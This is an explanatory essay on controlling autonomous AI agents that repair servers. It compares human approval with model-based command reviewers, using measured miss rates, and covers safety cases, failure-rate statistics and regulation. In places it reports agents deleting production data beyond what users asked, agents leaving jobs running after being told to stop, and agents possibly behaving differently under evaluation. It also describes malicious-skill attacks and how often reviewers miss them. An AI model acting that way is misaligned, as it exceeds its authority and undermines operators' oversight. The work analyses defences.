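This is direct evidence that human review can fail badly, but it comes from Anthropic, which wants its customers to use auto mode. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. An engineer responsible for a real customer database would probably read more carefully, at least for the first few prompts. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked in this study.

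Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work, so the difference may not be due to the reviewer.

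### Automation bias and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. People may follow a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An engineer who has approved 50 sensible proposals has good reason to trust the next one, but the review is meant to catch the rare proposal that is wrong.

Watching an agent closely also defeats part of the purpose of having one. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following every step would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Other interviewees adjusted their attention to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available.

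The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about supervising automated industrial processes. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. But people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and they lose skills they don't use. The failures that remain are unusual, so the person needs more skill than before to handle them, despite having had less practice.

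If an agent has handled every full disk on the database server for a year, the engineer it wakes at 3 a.m. may not have looked at the write-ahead log in all that time. The problem is also probably unusual, because otherwise the agent would have handled it. A company can let its engineers repair some faults by hand to stay in practice, although this loses some of the time the agent saves. It can also use Anthropic's method and occasionally show reviewers a harmful command that won't run, to find out how many they catch.

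### What the approver has to see

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a command without enough information about what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the approver would have to read the script to know what it does.

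*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this information makes, using a model as the approver. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, an ordinary-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the approver saw only the command, harm occurred in 44% of the dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked 52% of the harmless twins.

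The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container and reports which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the container. When the approver saw this report along with the command, harm fell to 1% and the approver blocked none of the twins. In Caper's standard version, which also shows the approver the conversation, harm was 8% and the approver blocked 1% of the twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 4%, but the approver still blocked 62% of the twins.

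Wu, Chen and colleagues designed both the system and these tasks. A human approver might do better or worse than their model, but nobody can distinguish two commands with identical text without knowing what they do. Caper's method is harder to apply to a live server because the operator would need an isolated clone for the trial run.

For the full disk, a useful request to compress old logs might look like this:

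| What the approver judges | What the request shows | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The main production server, not the standby; 212 files in one log directory, 40 gigabytes in total | A fixed program that looks up the server and lists the files |
| Expected effect | About 36 gigabytes freed, or 36 minutes at the current rate; no program has the files open | A trial on a clone |
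| Way back | Decompression, which needs up to 40 gigabytes of free space | The runbook |
| Evidence | Which program is writing a gigabyte a minute, with readings from 3:04 a.m. | The monitoring system |

A person or model reviewing a command should not rely on the agent's own description of it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before auto mode's reviewing model sees a command, because a persuasive explanation could lead that model to a bad decision. A person could be misled in the same way. At PocketOS, the agent had apparently misidentified the volume as a staging one, so a request for approval would probably have named staging as the target. Looking up the volume in Railway's system would have shown that it held production data.

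### Rules, models and tiers

Software can review commands too, most simply by applying fixed rules, such as blocking any deletion outside a temporary directory. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A model can handle unfamiliar commands, but it is slower and less consistent. A tiered design uses rules for the clear cases and a model for the rest.

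One tiered reviewer comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. It converts each command into a standard form and calculates a risk score,

score = 0.3*m* + 0.3*l* + 0.3*k* + 0.1*s*,

where each term is between 0 and 1. The term *m* reflects what the command does, *l* the location it affects, *k* its similarity to known risky patterns, and *s* its structure, such as commands nested inside others. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a model.

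Liu and colleagues tested it on 549 single commands, of which 329 were harmless and 220 were dangerous. Most of the dangerous commands came from collections that security testers use to simulate attacks.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text rules | 82.7% | 0% |
| A model that judges every command | 32.7% | 11.2% |
| CARE's rules alone | 24.1% | 1.8% |
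| CARE with its model | 24.1% | 0.9% |

The best of these reviewers missed almost a quarter of the dangerous commands. CARE consulted its model on only 23 commands, and the model's contribution was to release three harmless ones that the rules would have blocked.

In another test, the reviewing model made CARE less safe than its rules alone. Liu and colleagues used a different set of 600 commands, which a model had written in response to attack instructions. With no reviewer, 75% of them ran successfully in a test container. CARE's rules alone cut that to 37%, but the figure rose to 52.5% when the reviewing model could release commands that the rules had stopped.

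*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) limits the reviewing model's power to overrule the rules. The model can always raise the risk rating that the rules assign, but it can lower the rating only with separate clearance for that particular action, and it can't cancel the most serious findings. Cases that are still unclear go to another model, which can read files but not change anything. In one measurement, ClawSentry made 1,150 model reviews for 8,310 events.

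The tests of ClawSentry used malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. In the benchmark's published results, attacks on five combinations of agent and model succeeded in 33.5% to 49.7% of cases without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% with it. On clean tasks with clean skills, agents completed 98.7% of the work with ClawSentry and 100% without it. In a separate test, ClawSentry's check of new packages rejected three or four of 53 harmless ones, depending on the model used. These results are encouraging for defence against attackers, but they don't show whether ClawSentry would stop an agent that picks the wrong directory by mistake.

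### Auto mode's published errors

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project need no review. A model reviews most other actions, including shell commands. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged.

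In 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look cut this to 0.4% but made the reviewer miss more harmful actions. In Anthropic's test of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick decision missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The full process also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

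In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. This is a particular concern for event triggers because, when an alert starts the agent, no user is in the session to give or refuse consent, and the agent has only an assignment that somebody saved earlier.

An outside test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study that used 128 variations on four operations tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing old files. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the reviewing model, but it also missed 70% of the harmful ones that did. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Anthropic has strengthened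 auto mode since the study.

| Reviewer | What it judged | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode | Variations on four operations tasks | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
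| CARE | Single commands | 24% of 220 | 0.9% of 329 |
| ClawSentry | Malicious and clean skills | 9–15% of attacks succeeded | 1.3% of clean tasks failed |

The difference between 11% and 81% probably comes more from the cases than from the reviewer. The testers' command was clearly dangerous, whereas the harm in the operations tasks often depended on which branch or job the user had meant. An agent that repairs servers will usually face the second kind of problem. For example, restarting a service is an ordinary command that does damage only if the agent picks the wrong service or the wrong time.

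Wu, Chen and colleagues compared several reviewers on the same 682 coding tasks. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a reviewer, 15.0% with CARE, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the testers' 13.6%, unless engineers responsible for production are far more careful. They may well be, but Anthropic's experiment didn't include them.

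### When both reviewers miss the same command

An operator can require both a human and a model to allow a command. Take some invented numbers. Of 1,000 commands, 2 are harmful, and the human misses 30% of harmful commands while the model misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the average number of harmful commands that get through is

2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12.

But if the human misses every command that the model misses, the average is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as with the model alone, and the human review only adds delay.

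In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of those, leaving 110. Asking a person to read every prompt as well would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, given how many they caught overall.

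A human and a second model are likely to miss the same bad commands when both read the same shell command and neither sees its effect. Automation bias can make this worse if the human sees the model's verdict of "safe" before deciding. An operator could hide the verdict until the human has decided, or give the human different information, such as the command's target and the server's current state.

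The order of review also matters. Some operators will want a human to see only the commands that the model blocks, because the human then gets far fewer prompts. The next table uses the same invented numbers, with the model also blocking 0.4% of harmless commands, as auto mode did at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Harmful commands that run, per 1,000 | Prompts for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.6 | 1,000 |
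| Model alone | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both must allow it, misses independent | 0.12 | About 994 |
| Both must allow it, human misses all that the model misses | 0.4 | About 994 |
| Human may release what the model blocks | 0.88 | About 6 |

In the last row, the model misses 0.4 harmful commands, and the human wrongly releases 30% of the 1.6 it blocks. The combined total is worse than that of either reviewer alone. But someone who reads six prompts instead of 1,000 should be more careful with each. If the human's miss rate fell to 5%, the total would be 0.48, which is still slightly worse than letting the model's blocks stand.

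A model can review commands quickly. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, so reviewing 25 commands would add about 80 seconds. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute, that delay would cost roughly $1,300, compared with $20,000 for a 20-minute wait for a human. Even a reviewer that misses a quarter of harmful commands is worth that cost, whether or not the operator also requires human approval.

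### Approving a class of commands in advance

An engineer can approve a class of commands in advance, such as compressing logs more than a week old in three named directories, instead of judging each command separately. The engineer can do this during the day, test the commands and ask a colleague to check the limits. If the class covers 200 repairs a year, half an hour of review comes to nine seconds per repair, but one oversight can affect all 200.

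Rules that approve a whole class of commands tend to become too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can, so Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules.

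For the 3 a.m. alert, advance approval is better for narrow actions such as compressing those logs or enlarging the disk within fixed limits. The repair can start at once, and a half-awake engineer would add little to a decision that colleagues have already made carefully. Unusual actions, such as disconnecting the second database server, are better approved one command at a time, because nobody could have judged the circumstances beforehand. The engineer approving them should receive the four kinds of information in the compression example.

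In a middle option, which *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists among the established forms of automation, the system acts unless a human vetoes the action. This can work during office hours, when someone is likely to be watching. At 3 a.m., a ten-minute veto period would usually delay the command by ten minutes without anyone reviewing it.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the reviewing model keeps blocking the agent at night. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run. On the database server, fixed code should then alert the on-call engineer, because the disk will still be filling.

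## The evidence a critical system would require

An engineer who approves a class of repairs in advance is relying on the agent to act safely in incidents that haven't happened yet. In industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power and railways, developers often have to justify this kind of reliance with a safety case before a system goes into service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

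### A safety case for the full-disk agent

A safety case needs a claim precise enough to disprove, and "the agent is safe" is too vague. For the database server, the claim might be that when the agent responds to the full-disk alert by running shell commands without approval, its mistakes will cost the company less than waiting would, and the company will survive the worst of them. The claim would apply to one PostgreSQL server behind an online shop, one version of the model, and one account with a written list of permissions.

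The argument then divides the claim into smaller ones that engineers can check.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't alter or delete the backups | Engineers try to do so through the agent's shell and fail | Somebody later widens the account's rights |
| The company can restore the database | A test restore every month | A restore loses the orders placed since the last backup |
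| An engineer hears of trouble within ten minutes | Drills at night | The engineer sleeps through the call |
| No other system depends on this server | A list of connected systems | Somebody connects one and doesn't update the list |
| **Weakest link:** the agent does serious harm in fewer than 4 alerts in 1,000 | The agent's record so far | The record is short, and future incidents may differ |

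A night or two of testing would show whether the agent can reach the backups and whether the engineer's phone rings. That is too short to establish a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, the 0.4% limit given earlier for a $5 million loss.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has handled *n* independent incidents without doing harm. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving

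(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for estimating the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered.

Microsoft suggests two to four weeks of observation, which produces only a short record. The next table assumes five incidents a week and, for short records, gives the exact bound, which is slightly lower than 3/*n*.

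| Clean runs | Time at five a week | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 weeks | 26% |
| 20 | 4 weeks | 14% |
| 150 | 30 weeks | 2% |
| 750 | Almost 3 years | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | Over 11 years | 0.1% |

Four weeks may be long enough when mistakes are cheap. For a mistake that costs $100,000, the earlier limit on the error rate was 20%, and 20 clean runs are enough to show that the agent is below it. They are far too few to show that it is below 0.4%, the limit for a $5 million loss.

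Runs have to be counted separately for each trigger, since a good record with memory alerts is weak evidence about how the agent will handle full disks. If the five weekly incidents come from five different triggers, each trigger has only four runs after four weeks, and the bound is 53%.

How carefully anyone looked for harm also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the researchers' detection methods were, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a company notices only half of its agent's harmful actions, the upper bound on the rate of harm after 20 apparently clean runs rises from 14% to 28%.

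A perfect agent and one that fails in 1% of incidents would probably both have clean records after 20 runs. Both would then have the same upper bound on their failure rate, so the bound shouldn't be treated as an estimate of that rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when the bounds are used in a later decision. They write that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommend using everything already known about the risk.

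Following that advice gives a different number, because someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean runs. That is 4.5% after 20 runs and 0.4% after about 250. If earlier evidence is worth another 100 clean runs, the estimate starts at about 1% and falls to 0.8% after four weeks of watching, so nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence. A company that could survive the $5 million loss can reasonably use this average, but the 95% bound is safer if the loss would bankrupt it.

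Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived a similar result for software in continuous use. If an observer begins in complete ignorance and a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After four clean weeks, the agent has a 50% chance of another four and a 7% chance of a clean year. It would need to have run cleanly for 19 years to have a 95% chance of another clean year.

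### Simulated incidents

Simulation can produce runs much faster. If each simulation of a full disk takes ten minutes, one test server can complete 3,000 runs in three weeks, and ten servers can complete them in about two days. Engineers can also stage faults that might occur on a real server once in a decade.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after 20 years and found that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt then concerns the test itself, including the oracle, which decides whether each run succeeded. An oracle that checks only whether the alert has cleared would count a loop of restarts as a success. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that current evaluation results can change with minor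 differences in wording and only partly reflect real use.

The 1993 paper describes a cautious way to allow for such doubts, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test is false. Suppose the simulator represents 95% of real incidents, and 3,000 clean runs limit the failure rate for those to 0.1%. Counting every other incident as a failure gives an overall bound of

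0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%.

More simulated runs would barely change this. To reach 0.4%, the simulator would have to represent 99.7% of real incidents.

A company can check that percentage against its old tickets, because it doesn't matter who repaired the fault. If engineers review 1,000 past incidents and find that the simulator could have produced every one, the share it misses is probably below 0.3%. At five incidents a week, 1,000 tickets is less than four years of records. Many companies already have that many, so this check is a good first step for an operator who wants strong evidence quickly.

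### When the count starts again

All these calculations hold only if future incidents resemble past ones and the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it for another. If the company moves its database to another storage system or rewrites the agent's saved assignment, the old runs become weaker evidence.

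An attempt to fix one fault in ordinary software can introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini think that only a long period without failures can show that it hasn't. A new model version is a bigger change, and engineers can't read through what changed as they can with a program. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, no version accumulates more than 130 runs. Even if none of those runs fails, engineers can only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.3% per run.

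The vendor's previous success is limited evidence that a new version will be reliable enough. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If four versions in a row have met the 0.4% limit, the chance that the fifth will is 5/6, or 83%. The new version may well be better than the old one, but the operator should rerun the simulated incidents and return to review mode before relying on that.

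A clean record on ordinary incidents, however long, can't limit the failure rate under attack, because the attacker chooses what to send the agent. Suppose one alert text in a million would lead the agent to delete a database. The agent would almost certainly handle 3,000 ordinary incidents without encountering such a text, but an attacker who discovers one could use it the next day.

### Failure rates in functional safety

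Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have faced this problem for decades. Their field, functional safety, covers the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one range of failure rates for functions that act continuously or more than once a year, and another for functions that act less often.

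| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed | Failures per demand, for rare demands | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

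The values in the columns for failure-free operation and demands come from applying the rule of three to the most lenient end of each range. An agent that answers five alerts a week would fall under the hourly rates. If it failed on 0.4% of alerts, it would do serious harm about once a year, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, which is 12 times the highest rate that even SIL 1 allows. The comparison is loose, because the standard covers failures of safety functions and a mistake on a shop's database usually endangers nobody. But it shows that a failure rate can make financial sense for a company and still be far too high for equipment that protects people.

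Nobody can test a system for 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The standard therefore relies heavily on recommended development practices. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still didn't agree on what reliability they could claim from following those practices.

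In 1993 they also considered whether other evidence, such as mathematical proof or the success of similar products, could fill the gap. They concluded that combining these sources would justify somewhat more confidence, but nowhere near enough for requirements like civil aviation's, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Adding a second, separately written program helps less than engineers might hope, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

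Engineers can instead arrange the plant so that nobody has to trust the software that much. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that barred engineers from assuming a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Any further protection had to come from separate mechanisms. A waterworks could fit a mechanical limiter to the chlorine pump. If the agent caused an excessive dose once in 100 alerts and the limiter failed once in 1,000 demands, an overdose would get through once in 100,000 alerts, provided the failures were independent. Engineers can test a limiter thousands of times, and the agent can't change it through a shell.

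### AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official advice on using AI with physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles are voluntary.

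The agencies are blunter about language models than they usually are about agents. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial environments, and it can produce plausible but false information. The agencies conclude that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". OT means operational technology, and "safety" here always means physical safety.

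Some waterworks could still use language models. The principles say these models typically run in a company's business network, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access into that network. An agent could therefore read exported disk measurements and wake an engineer. Giving the agent a standing shell on a machine inside the plant would conflict with that advice, even if it used the shell only to compress logs.

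For AI that controls equipment directly, CISA and its partners advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. "Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", so some unreviewed control remains possible. But the agencies also want operators to do the following:

1. Test the system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware.
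2. Move it into production for further testing only after that.
3. Set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and keep conventional automation or manual control ready to take over.

Microsoft's two to four weeks of observation take place in production, so under these principles they would come near the end of testing. The principles don't specify how many successful tests are enough, so the operator has to calculate the number.

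Decisions that concern safety can be hard to recognize. An agent that sees only that a server's disk is full may be unable to tell that a chlorine dose depends on that server. CISA and its partners hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, so the operator has to find such connections before giving the agent any authority.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties for some of these systems. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that helps keep a waterworks' dosing system safe would probably qualify, while one that clears logs for an online shop would not. Many agents are harder to classify, such as a general operations agent that a power company installs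 on servers whose failure might endanger someone.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page that incorporates the amendments of July 2026. The law firm activeMind.legal reproduces the more detailed wording of 2024. The people in charge must be able to interpret the system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must remain aware of automation bias and be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

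None of this requires a human to approve every command. A developer could argue that an agent in autonomous mode complies if an operator can watch it, stop it and undo its work. That argument is reasonable for an agent that spends several minutes on a reversible repair during the day. It is much weaker at 3 a.m. if nobody is watching, or for a deletion that takes nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS. The requirement for a safe state is also hard to meet, because some coding agents leave background jobs running after the user tells them to stop. If an agent stopped halfway through a repair, the operator would have to know what state the server was in.

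These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, Article 14 therefore won't stop a European water company from running an agent in autonomous mode, though other laws may.

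### Finding the hazards of one command

An operator can avoid depending on the agent's failure rate by making every permitted action harmless, as the fixed-action catalogue tries to do. The safety case is then most likely to fail because engineers have missed a way those actions could do harm. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding such harms. They argue that checking components one at a time is not enough, because risks often come from interactions between them.

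STPA has four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Third, they ask when each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out why a controller might give it anyway.

For example, a waterworks could use a cloud server to supply readings to the controller that sets the chlorine dose. The server is an older type that must be stopped before its disk can be enlarged. The loss would be people drinking wrongly dosed water, and the hazard would be the controller working from old readings. The command is "stop the server and enlarge its disk".

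| How the command could be unsafe | What happens at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The disk fills, the database crashes, and the readings stop without warning |
| The agent gives it | The readings stop while water continues to flow, and the controller keeps using the last dose |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time | The server stops before an operator has switched to manual dosing |
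| The effect lasts too long | The server doesn't restart, and the last reading becomes dangerously old |

An agent would give this command because the disk is filling and the command is a standard repair. Nothing in the agent's feedback shows that a pump depends on the server. The agent, the server and the dosing controller could all work as their designers intended and still put the wrong dose in the water.

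The analysis suggests two rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. Fixed code should block a server shutdown unless the controller confirms that dosing is under manual control. The controller should also raise an alarm and move to a preset safe dose whenever its latest reading is more than, say, two minutes old. The second rule would protect the water if the disk filled up, the network failed or an engineer restarted the wrong machine.

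A catalogue of three actions produces 12 questions of this kind, which a team could work through in a day. With an open shell, the team could examine only broad classes of commands, such as deletion. STPA also produces no failure rate, and it can miss a connection that is missing from the drawing. It works best alongside simulated incidents, because the team can add each unsafe case it finds to the simulator.

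### Engineers and scripts without such proof

Supporters of autonomous mode can object that almost nobody meets this standard. A company may put a new engineer on call after a few weeks, and nobody requires 3,000 clean runs before scheduling a nightly script. If people cause harm more often than the agent would, requiring this evidence only for the agent could make the system less safe.

Littlewood and Strigini accept part of this reasoning. They give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons are known to make many mistakes. By that standard, the agent only has to do better than the engineer who would otherwise repair the server. If engineers make a harmful change in 5% of night-time incidents, the agent needs 59 clean runs, or about 12 weeks, to bring its 95% bound below that rate. If the engineers' rate is only 0.1%,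 the agent needs the full 3,000 runs.

Few companies know which of these figures is closer to their own. A company that wants to use the objection should first count in its own records how often its engineers made an incident worse.

People and scripts also come with evidence beyond their record in the job. Reactor operators have to pass simulator examinations. These include few exercises, but examiners know from long experience how people who pass tend to cope with unfamiliar faults. They have no comparable experience with a model released last month. A colleague can read a script and test each branch. That doesn't prove the script is safe, as AWS's outage in October 2025 showed, but an agent with an open shell can't be checked this way.

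Average failure rates also don't show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a false alert reaches 1,000 servers. If a different engineer handles each server and each has a 1% chance of damaging it, about ten servers will be damaged. If the same agent handles all of them and misreads the alert in one case out of 200, the average is only five, but each misreading damages all 1,000 at once. A company can repair ten servers while the others keep working, but it can't do that when all of them are damaged, so the agent's lower average would offer little reassurance for an electricity network.

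The objection to waiting for this evidence is strongest when the existing arrangement is poor. A small company with no night staff may have to choose between an imperfect agent and a five-hour outage, and waiting for 3,000 clean runs would mean many more such outages. A waterworks with trained operators and separate alarms already controls its risk. Littlewood and Strigini advise scepticism about adding new software that needs extreme reliability to such a system, and the waterworks has much less to gain from using an agent whose reliability is unproven.
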